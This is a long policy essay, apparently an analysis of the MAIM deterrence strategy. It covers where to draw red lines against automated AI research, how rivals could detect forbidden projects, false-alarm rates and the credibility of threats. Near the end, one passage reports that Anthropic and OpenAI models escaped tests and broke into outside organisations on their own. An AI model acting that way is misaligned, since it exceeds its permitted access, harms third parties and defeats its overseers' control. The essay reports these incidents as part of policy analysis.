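Abecassis prefers a much earlier line, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could detect a crossing far more easily and would have more time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe frontier data centres as so large and hot that their owners could not easily put them underground. But this line would also forbid the most, since the same chips are used in medicine, business and science, and Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of those benefits. It would amount to preventing advanced AI altogether, which is a different strategy from MAIM.

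An early line has another drawback in late 2026 because the leading developers crossed most of the plausible ones years ago. They already have the chips and data centres, and telling them to give these up would be compellence, which is harder than deterrence. A ban on new construction would be closer to deterrence but would leave in place the computers on which a recursion might start.

| Candidate line | Can a state reach the danger without crossing it? | Can outsiders see a crossing? | How much ordinary AI use does it forbid? | How much time does it leave? |
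|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Possibly, through slower research that people direct | Poorly | Very little | Months on most forecasts; weeks or days on some |
| Listed dangerous capabilities | Yes, if the decisive capability is not on the list | Partly, by testing released models | A great deal, because capabilities arrive together | None where a model has the capability already |
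| Cap on computing power for training | Yes, through better algorithms and later training | Fairly well for the largest projects | Little, if the cap is high | Probably more than a line at recursion |
| Limits on chip production or data centres | Yes, if existing chips are enough | Well | Most | Probably years |

### Crossing a line by degrees

Abecassis doubts that a state would cross a line drawn at automated research on any identifiable day. He worries about what strategists call salami slicing, in which a government takes what it wants in pieces too small to justify a war over any one of them. He cites Ukraine and Taiwan as familiar cases. In AI this can happen without anyone intending it, because each new model helps researchers a little more than the last. If AI does 40 percent of a company's research in one month and 43 percent in the next, a rival can't cite the increase as a reason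 to attack.

Forbidding the abilities that make a recursion possible, instead of the recursion itself, does not solve this. Abecassis argues that frontier models improve broadly, so a company that makes its model better at programming for its customers also makes it better at AI research, even if it did not intend to. A ban on improving AI research ability would in practice prevent companies from building better programming models. Developers also cannot predict how good their next model will be at, for instance, finding flaws in software. They find out only after building it, so they cannot promise to stay below a threshold.

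His remaining objection is that a response to automated research would come "as late in the game as one could possibly react". A company might use AI agents for permitted software development one day and set the same agents to improving themselves the next. He fears this could quickly lead to something decisive, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

Anthropic's record in 2026 is a useful test of the first objection, because the company set itself a threshold for AI-driven acceleration and then had to decide whether it had crossed it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions: overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that still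 fell short of doubling the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

In a later filing for investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

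*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's unusually good access to Anthropic. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question, studied unpublished performance data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

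A foreign government would normally know far less. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The steady acceleration became visible only after METR added unreleased models. Specialists misjudged the acceleration too. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who test models at METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

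This strongly supports Abecassis's argument about gradual crossing. But it weakens the case for MAIM less than it might seem, because the disagreement at Anthropic is about whether the speed-up has reached twofold, and even a poor estimate could distinguish twofold from tenfold. A state that wants to deter a recursion can tolerate an unclear threshold if, well before the danger begins, it can tell that a project has crossed it. Whether it can depends on how fast a recursion would go.

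### Vague threats and precise ones

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never defined "sufficiently", and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws also rely on words like "reasonable", which constrain people even though no statute can list everything that is unreasonable. They add that tax law, one of the few areas without such standards, is especially fragile. Delaney gives the example of NATO, which has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before an ally shoots it down. Russia is probably more careful as a result.

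A vague threat even helps against salami slicing. If China announced that it would sabotage any American company in which AI did more than half of the research, American companies would have a good reason to stop at 49 percent but no reason to stop earlier. If China named no number, they wouldn't know how far they could safely go.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat triggered by "AGI" would be empty, since rivals would not know what to expect. They want states to start with a somewhat ambiguous line and clarify it through talks about particular developments. If talks fail, a state could use mild sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far.

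Their examples show that vague threats can deter, but AI lacks two things that help in those cases. Both governments would recognise a blackout and agree that it was serious, but they may not agree that an AI project has become a recursion, or that a recursion is dangerous. In law, a judge hears the evidence and decides what was reasonable, but nobody has that authority over Washington and Beijing. The lack of attacks on the power grid is also weak evidence by itself that vague threats work, because countries have many other reasons not to attack it.

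The larger problem with vagueness is that it weakens the assurance that those who comply will be left alone. "One more step and I shoot" works because the listener knows what a step is. An American company that wanted to comply with a vague Chinese threat could not tell which projects were safe, and the American government could not tell whether China had sabotaged a project in response to a violation or was using the threat as an excuse. A state could reduce this problem by saying precisely which projects it will leave alone while staying vague about which it will punish. It might promise never to sabotage a project that stayed under a stated amount of computing power, or one whose owners let inspectors confirm that people approved each new model. Companies would then know how to stay safe, but not exactly how far past those limits they could go before being punished.

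Hendrycks and Khoja have the better argument in the narrow dispute over precision. Abecassis is stronger on the practical problem, because a state can clarify a vague line through dialogue only if both sides have roughly the same information about what is happening in the laboratories.

### How long a rival could wait

Abecassis also disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about speed. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models predict automated research would compress many years of progress into months, though METR found significant disagreement. More recently, Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation from Anthropic's acceleration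 leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is near the short end of "months to years".

The faster a project runs, the larger the lead it gains before a rival stops it, which affects where to draw the line. Suppose a project runs at a constant multiple of normal speed while its rival continues at normal speed, and the rival takes three months to notice and stop it. At ten times normal speed, the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration, the project makes 30 months of progress while the rival makes three, so the lead grows by 27 months. At twice normal speed, the project makes six months of progress and the lead grows by three.

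| Speed of the project | Progress in three months | Growth in the lead | Time to add 12 months to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 6 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| 5 times normal | 15 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 10 times normal | 30 months | 27 months | 40 days |

Chinese models might slip nine months behind, according to a recent warning. A twofold speed-up left alone for three months would increase a lead of that size by a third, and a tenfold speed-up would quadruple it.

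At twofold speed, the line can be drawn at the recursion itself. A rival that notices late has lost only a little and still has time for protests, talks and limited pressure. At tenfold speed, a line at the start of the recursion is too late for any response that takes three months. The rival would have to act during the preparations, when a company had AI that could do the research and enough chips to run thousands of copies, but people were still directing the work.

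The fastest progress at which a state can still draw the line at the recursion depends on how large an extra lead it can tolerate and how long it needs to respond. If it can tolerate 12 months and needs three to respond, progress must stay at or below five times the normal speed. If it needs six months to respond, the limit falls to three times. These figures are illustrative, and the true ones, particularly for tolerance, are unknown.

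The calculation also underestimates the waiting state's potential loss in one respect, because a recursion would probably speed up as it went. The last of the three months could matter more than the first two together. In another respect it overestimates the loss, because the rival would probably be using AI in its own research. If both sides ran at twice normal speed, neither would gain on the other.

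Delaney notices a tension in the case for MAIM. If AI improves too slowly, the leader never gets far enough ahead to threaten anyone, and if it improves too fast, the rival sees the danger too late. MAIM needs a pace in between. A recursion lasting months to years would probably fit, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a line at recursion could work on the forecasts they accept. But Abecassis's argument doesn't depend on a recursion taking only days. At tenfold speed, even a recursion that lasted a year would put the project more than two years further ahead before a three-month response took effect.

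As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use the inspections MAIM encourages to enforce earlier lines with wider margins. This concedes a good deal to Abecassis and makes the later line depend on cooperation that does not exist yet.

### At what percentage should a rival act?

In September 2026 Anthropic published the most direct measurement so far of how close a company is to automating its own research. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a way to show the public what it could not otherwise see. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had explained that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development.

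*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26 percent figure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", the grade just below full autonomy, means that AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

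MAIM's definition of a recursion requires full autonomy, so none of Anthropic's research counted as one, and none would have counted even if Claude had led all of it. Other parts of the definition would not have helped a foreign observer. Hendrycks once described the red line as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. 杨 reported for a Chinese financial site, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, that Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at the same time. Their work is not a recursion because people still supervise it.

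The share of research tasks that AI can do is also different from how much it speeds up research. Suppose that tasks are done one after another, that AI finishes its share instantly, and that people do the rest at their old pace. If AI does 26 percent of the tasks, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. At 50 percent it goes twice as fast, at 80 percent five times and at 90 percent ten times. Most of the speedup comes as the share approaches 100 percent, because the total time depends only on the tasks left to people.

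Real laboratories do not work like this queue. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up when the latest published share was only 26 percent, perhaps because AI also helps with tasks that it does not lead. There is also no agreed way to calculate how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast, and puts another group's estimate at around eight times. Anthropic had suggested that the figure was nearer forty.

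Even so, the queue helps a rival decide when to act. If it attacked at 26 percent, its target would be a company whose staff still supervised all of its research, at a speed that is tolerable by the previous calculation. Waiting until 100 percent would probably mean acting too late. If the rival can tolerate a fivefold speed-up for three months, the queue puts the latest safe point at 80 percent, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a given speed may arrive at a lower percentage than the queue implies. Around half seems a sensible point for a rival to demand an explanation and prepare a response, though it should not expect much time after that. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year.

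But the percentage would make a bad trigger for sabotage. Anthropic chose to publish it, and a company that expected an attack at 50 percent could stop publishing, divide its tasks differently or have an employee click "approve" on each one. The percentage works better as an early warning, alongside the size of training runs and data centres. The trigger for sabotage could instead be AI systems designing and training their successors, above an agreed amount of computing power, without people approving each generation. The computing threshold would exempt university experiments. To stop approval from becoming a formality, states could add a minimum waiting period before a new model may work on the next one, which would also slow the cycle directly. By Anthropic's own figures, its work in August would be permitted, but Chinese officials would have only the company's word for that unless they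 could inspect the work or spy on it.

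## Detecting a forbidden project and avoiding false alarms

Suppose the United States and China both forbade AI systems to design their successors without human approval. To enforce that limit, each government would have to find the other's large computers, learn what they were running and learn whether anyone really approved the results. Finding the computers is by far the easiest, while the other two probably require spies or the other government's cooperation.

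### What outsiders can infer from satellite images

The least intrusive sources are satellite photographs and public records, such as permits and sales figures. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI used them to study Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, explain that the method relies mainly on cooling equipment. AI chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment outside a building shows roughly how much computing it can support.

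Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Epoch AI left out the northern buildings because they have few cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. Four other buildings have enough cooling for an estimated 286 megawatts of computing equipment. To tell whether they were running, the analysts looked for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured smears that moving fans produce in images. Epoch's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, also mentions cars parked outside. Three of the four buildings seemed to be operating by August.

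The images do not show the chips, so Epoch took separate estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assumed a gap of four months between sale and use, and concluded that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together they would match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a nearly fourfold range. TechSpot reports that Epoch's capacity estimates can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed alone.

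Even so, the study could reassure an American official who feared that Horinger secretly matched the best American sites. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated computing power, and no plausible error in the estimate would close that gap.

The official would still not know what the chips were doing. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves a variety of customers, and they infer from Huawei documents about its servers that much of it is for AI. The same machines could run a shopping assistant or thousands of automated researchers, and satellite images would not show which. Public images also arrive late. Epoch estimated that the site had 41,000 H100-equivalents in June and 81,000 in mid-August, but did not publish these estimates until November. Governments can look more often with their own satellites, but a recursion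 could begin in a finished building without any change outside.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly finds that publicly available images work well for following construction at a known site. Photographs of the foundations may even show how many rows of equipment a hall will hold. But the images work poorly for finding unknown sites or watching completed ones, and China has many sites to find. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 1,000 facilities there with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, of which Horinger accounts for roughly 1 percent. They also report that published estimates of the country's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

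### Spies and declarations

Espionage can uncover what satellites miss, including research plans, internal measurements and conversations about who approves a new model, and governments can use it now. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax" and expect intelligence agencies to be watching rival projects already, since that is their job. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks China has the easier task because American companies are more open to infiltration, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which partly offsets the American disadvantage.

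An honest source can still mislead a spy, because developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. An intercepted claim that it will automate research may reflect only an engineer's hopes. Spying also alarms the target, which cannot tell whether the spy is trying to check for a recursion or steal its methods. Arnold adds that botched spying missions almost led to dangerous escalations during the Cold War.

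A government could instead ask its rival to declare its data centres, its largest training runs and how much of its AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent was a voluntary declaration of this sort. A violator would lie, but a declaration gives outsiders a specific claim to check. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a large data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists' study found that the foundations were still unfinished that month. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35.

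Photographs exposed these discrepancies because the objects involved were large and outdoors. A false declaration about software would be much harder to catch. Companies already publish some of the relevant information, but the United States and China have no agreement to exchange it.

### Checks that need the other side's cooperation

Chip makers could build in a way to check each chip's location. The chip answers a coded message from a server at a known position, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. A cheater can delay the reply to make the chip look more distant, but can't make it look closer without extracting its secret key and putting the key in another machine.

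Location checks would help most against smuggling. They would show that a batch of chips had left the country where the buyer promised to keep them, but not what the chips were computing, and they would cover only chips whose makers took part. Horinger runs on Huawei chips, so a check built into Nvidia's would reveal nothing there. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described the work on location checks and AI-assisted inspection as early but promising, which is some way from a system that two rival powers could rely on for their security.

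Human inspectors could learn much more. Inside a data centre, they could count the chips, compare the operator's records with its electricity use, and ask staff whether they spend a week reviewing a new model or approve it with one click. Inspectors would miss anything the operator had stopped or moved before they came, so they would need to stay on site or arrive with little warning.

Governments have long inspected nuclear sites, but the nearest equivalent for AI research is METR's private review of Anthropic, which left the size of the speed-up uncertain even with the company's help. Inspectors could probably check more easily whether people still approved each model. But Anthropic invited METR in, and it would have far more to fear from Chinese officials, who might take its most valuable secrets.

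An AI inspector might reduce the fear that an inspection would expose a model's secrets. Both governments would examine the inspector in advance and run it on a sealed computer inside the data centre, where it could read the code and the records. It would report only whether the site complied, which would reveal almost nothing about how a model works. The operator would then erase everything except that verdict.

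It also gives the other government almost nothing to examine. After a "violation" verdict, officials would have to threaten sabotage on evidence they could neither check nor show to an ally. To accept a "compliant" verdict, they would have to believe that nobody had tampered with the inspector or fed it false records. AI-assisted verification is still a research idea in 2026. Arnold points out that Hendrycks and colleagues expected it to help "in the far future", and he worries that the tools may not exist until after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

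### Is a rival's progress too hard to see?

Arnold thinks MAIM needs much better information than governments are likely to get. They could mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. In his example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead in AI, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project and Beijing retaliates. The analysts could also miss a powerful new model design, and China could then reach superintelligence unopposed.

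He expects such errors partly because chips and data centres, the easiest things to count, are unreliable measures of progress. Better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and satellite images don't show them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also expects progress to come in rapid bursts and in many places at once, which any intelligence service would struggle to track. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also disputes the common assumption that great powers will be able to identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

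DeepSeek is good evidence that chip counts can mislead, but weaker evidence that a recursion could stay hidden. R1 was a single model that its maker released publicly. A recursion would need thousands of AI systems doing research at once, which would take more chips than all but a few organisations have. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, though nobody knows by how much. Arnold's case seems strongest on how the chips are used, because Epoch could estimate Horinger's size but had to guess at its use.

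The uncertainty could make both sides quick to attack. Arnold describes a government that reasons roughly like this: if our rival thinks we are close to superintelligence, it will attack us, so we should attack first. The rival can reason the same way, even if neither side is close.

Sarah Kreps, who argues for a faster, more transparent race, also treats ambiguity as the main danger. But transparency only calms a rival if the truth is reassuring. If Chinese officials had a perfect view of an American company six months from full automation, they would have a better reason to attack than if they were guessing. Good information prevents mistaken attacks, but to prevent attacks based on an accurate view of the project, the company would also have to stay within a limit that both sides accept.

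Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models. In their view, MAIM adds talks and inspections to a situation that is already bad.

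MAIM does not create the uncertainty, but a state that adopts it also prepares sabotage and announces when it would use it. An intelligence error that might otherwise have led to a protest or a larger research budget could then lead to an attack. The threats also give the target more reason to hide its work, or to spread false information that understates its progress, as Arnold expects. So MAIM could make the general problem worse unless the inspections happen.

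### Threats that depend on the inspections they are meant to win

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to get inspections by threatening sabotage, which "gives states the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals". In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis argues that this is circular. Suppose Beijing threatens to sabotage any American recursion and demands inspections to make sure there isn't one. Without inspections, Beijing can't tell whether a recursion is under way, so Washington has little reason to expect that cheating would bring an attack. The threat therefore isn't credible enough to make Washington accept inspections.

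Abecassis suggests that to make a rival reveal a project it cannot find, a state would have to threaten things it can already find, such as ordinary data centres or even targets unconnected with AI. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. The government making the threat would also have to be very suspicious of whatever the coerced rival showed it.

The problem may be less circular than he suggests, because states already get some information from spies and satellites. That information might make a threat credible enough to win a small concession, such as a list of large data centres. The list would give them better information, which would make the next threat a little more credible.

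A state could also base its threat on whether a rival refuses inspections. The largest data centres are visible from space, and a government would certainly know if guards turned its inspectors away. It could announce that it would treat any site above a certain size as forbidden until inspectors had been inside, so it would not need to know beforehand what the site was doing. But the threat would cover many harmless sites and miss hidden ones. It would also amount to compellence, since it would demand that a country admit such inspectors, which neither country does today.

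A refusal to admit inspectors is ambiguous too, though Hendrycks and Khoja would count it, together with heavy protection, as strong evidence of hostile intent. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American government took Iraq's incomplete cooperation with inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons of mass destruction, but searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. An AI company may keep foreign inspectors out simply to protect valuable secrets.

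### Making military AI look different

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that states make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, because outsiders cannot tell the two apart. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, used the same idea. It required visible differences between bombers that could carry long-range cruise missiles and similar aircraft that could not, so that each side could count the other's missile-carrying bombers from above.

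For AI, a state might keep military systems in separate, declared buildings with their own chips and networks. Inspectors could then check a commercial data centre for military work without seeing the military systems themselves. Separation would cost money, because armed forces now benefit from commercial models and cloud services. It would also make the military sites easier to target. A government might still accept these drawbacks if separation made an attack on its other sites less likely.

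The proposal helps less with recursion. A company could automate its research in an ordinary commercial data centre, with no military purpose, and still alarm other countries. For MAIM, states need to distinguish AI that designs its successors from all other AI. They could adapt the proposal by confining highly automated AI research to a few declared sites and concentrating inspections there. States would still have to make sure that nobody was doing this research elsewhere, but inspectors at other sites would have a simpler task.

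### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if forbidden projects are rare. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is running one, and the detector catches 90 percent of forbidden projects but also raises the alarm for 10 percent of permitted ones. In 1,000 such cases, 50 projects are forbidden and the detector catches 45 of them. It also raises the alarm for 95 of the 950 permitted projects. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32 percent, are correct.

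Suppose the government waits for a second signal of the same quality, with errors independent of the first. The second signal confirms 90 percent of the 45 correct alarms and only 10 percent of the 95 false ones. That leaves 40.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones on average, so a confirmed alarm is right about 81 percent of the time. But the government now misses 9.5 of the 50 forbidden projects instead of 5.

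If the signals share a source of error, much of the improvement disappears. The third row of the table shows the case where the second signal has a 50 percent chance of being wrong about a permitted project whenever the first is wrong about it.

| Evidence required, per 1,000 cases | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right | Forbidden projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 of 50 |
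| Two independent signals | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% | 9.5 of 50 |
| Two signals that often share false alarms | 40.5 | 47.5 | 46% | 9.5 of 50 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why alarms would become less reliable if MAIM worked. Forbidden projects would become rarer, so a larger share of alarms would be false. If the chance of a forbidden project were 1 percent instead of 5, a single alarm would be right only about 8 percent of the time. False alarms also accumulate. A government that assessed a harmless rival once a year, with a 10 percent chance of error each time, would have a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm in five years.

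Whether 32 percent is enough to justify sabotage depends on how bad a government thinks each mistake would be. If it thinks missing a real project would be as bad as attacking a harmless one, it should wait until it is more than 50 percent sure the project is real. If a miss would be ten times worse, it should act on anything above about 9 percent. This is why Arnold's mistaken attack is plausible even when officials know their evidence is weak. It is also a reason to have mild responses available, since asking for an explanation does little harm if the alarm is false.

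Signals about AI projects are rarely independent. In Epoch's study, for example, Cottier and Bye tested their estimate for Horinger by calculating that the site would have used about 11 percent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold, which seems reasonable. But they had already used the same sales figures to estimate which chips were in the buildings, so an error in those figures could affect both the estimate and the test.

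Intelligence agencies face the same problem on a larger scale. Allies share reports, so a claim that seems to come from three countries may come from one informant. The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. A rival can also deliberately cause correlated errors by staging something that both satellites and spies will detect. An analyst needs to trace both reports to their origins before counting the second as confirmation of the first.

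### A Chinese ship and AI agents that broke out

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation.

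An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like finished work. One of CNN's sources said that it "almost started a war", but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that all four sources were anonymous and that CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying.

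The episode shows how evidence can look independent when it isn't. The report drew on both public and secret sources, but one chatbot had interpreted them together, so they were not two separate confirmations. Officials found the mistake by going back to the underlying intelligence. They could do the same before any act of sabotage, ideally with reviewers who had no part in the original report and did not rely on the same AI system. The military could also have searched the ship, but there is no such simple check for a recursion, and a government that feared one might feel it had no time for a review.

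The other warning of 2026 concerns attacks that no government ordered. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations on their own (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents shortly before. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) identifies one victim of OpenAI's models as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers had a very large number of cases to investigate.

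The victim of such a break-in sees that someone skilled has entered its network, perhaps from an American company's computers. If the victim were a Chinese AI laboratory and China expected American sabotage, the Chinese government could easily conclude that the sabotage had begun. To check this, it would have to rule out criminals, terrorists and a test that had gone wrong, and the company running the test might not yet know that its models had escaped.

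A government that wrongly blames a rival for an accident may retaliate, even if anonymous sabotage can deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. AI companies could make this less likely by keeping tamper-resistant records of what their agents do and quickly warning the victims of an accident. A warning might not convince anyone without records the victim could check, because a state that had carried out sabotage could also blame a test that got out of control.

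## Choosing a threat that a rival state will believe

A government that has found a forbidden project, and has ruled out an accident or a false alarm, must decide what to threaten. It could threaten only the project, or it could threaten wider retaliation, such as sanctions or attacks on other industries and the armed forces. Wider retaliation would hurt the rival more, but it might start a war between nuclear powers, so the rival has more reason to doubt the threat.

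### Threatening the project or the country behind it

The responses in *Superintelligence Strategy* range from covert sabotage, through cyberattacks and physical attacks, to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis notes that broader hostilities are deterrence by punishment rather than by denial. He adds that strategists often consider denial more stable, as long as the threat is credible.

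A rival can easily believe a threat to wreck its AI project, partly because a state that fears the project would benefit directly from wrecking it. Bombing the rival's ports would bring no such benefit. It would show that the state keeps its word, but it would also give the rival another reason to hit back.

Superintelligence creates a further problem for punishment. A country can usually punish an act after it has succeeded, for example by imposing sanctions on an invader. But if an AI project gave its owner overwhelming power, nobody could punish the owner afterwards. Rivals would therefore have to impose any penalty before the project is finished, at about the same time as the sabotage.

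### When racing stops being worthwhile

A short calculation shows how the two kinds of threat compare. Let G be the gain from a successful project and C the loss if a rival stops it. C includes the wasted investment and any punishment on top. Let R be the value of holding back, and s the chance that the rival stops the project. Racing brings G with probability 1 − s and costs C with probability s, so it pays when

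(1 − s)G − sC > R.

The left side equals G − s(G + C). Deterrence therefore needs

s > (G − R) / (G + C).

The units are arbitrary, so the table sets G at 100 and varies the other two values.

| Loss if the project is stopped (C) | Value of holding back (R) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 91% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 55% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% |
| 10 | −50 | Over 100%, so no chance is enough |
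| 100 | −50 | 75% |

A state with little to lose, and nothing to gain from holding back, will race unless it thinks sabotage is at least 91 percent likely to succeed. This is MAIM in its simplest form, a threat to sabotage the project without added punishment or reassurance. Adding heavy punishment lowers the required likelihood to 50 percent. Reassurance alone lowers it nearly as much, to 55 percent, if holding back is worth 40, perhaps because the state's rival accepts the same limit and both countries go on selling ordinary AI. With both reassurance and heavy punishment, 30 percent is enough.

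Fear of the rival makes deterrence harder. Suppose a government expects its rival to build superintelligence even if the government itself holds back. Holding back would then mean living under the rival's power, which is worse than its position today, so R is negative. If R is −50 and C is only 10, the formula gives 136 percent. Even a government that was certain of sabotage would rather lose 10 on a wrecked project than 50 by submitting. Threats can work only if holding back is better than having the project wrecked (R > −C). Heavy punishment would raise C enough to meet that condition, but the government would then face disaster either way, and leaders in that position may well gamble.

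Adding a point of reassurance (R) also lowers the required chance more than adding a point of punishment (C) does, whenever that chance is below 100 percent. Starting from the barest threat, adding 40 points of reassurance lowers the required chance by 36 percentage points, while adding 90 points of punishment lowers it by 41.

Reassuring a rival is difficult because a promise made now may not bind a state that later gains a decisive advantage. As a partial remedy, Delaney suggests building American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit, and China would need a way to check that the systems had the rule.

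The value of G is also disputed. If Fearon is right that superintelligence would not let one state disarm another, G might be 50 instead of 100. With C at 10 and R at 40, the required chance then falls from 55 percent to 17 percent. The belief that superintelligence would bring total dominance gives states a reason to threaten sabotage but also makes those threats less likely to work.

The formula assumes that a government weighs gains and losses evenly, which real governments may not do. Abecassis thinks that a cautious leadership might hold back even if racing were the better choice on average, to avoid the risk of losing a huge investment or starting a war. He also thinks that fear or ambition could push leaders the other way. Private companies do most of the work, and their gains and losses differ from their country's. A government might let them continue because it was afraid of spoiling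 its chance of winning. A threat to Beijing or Washington therefore deters only if that government is willing to restrain its own companies.

### Does holding back cost as much as being sabotaged?

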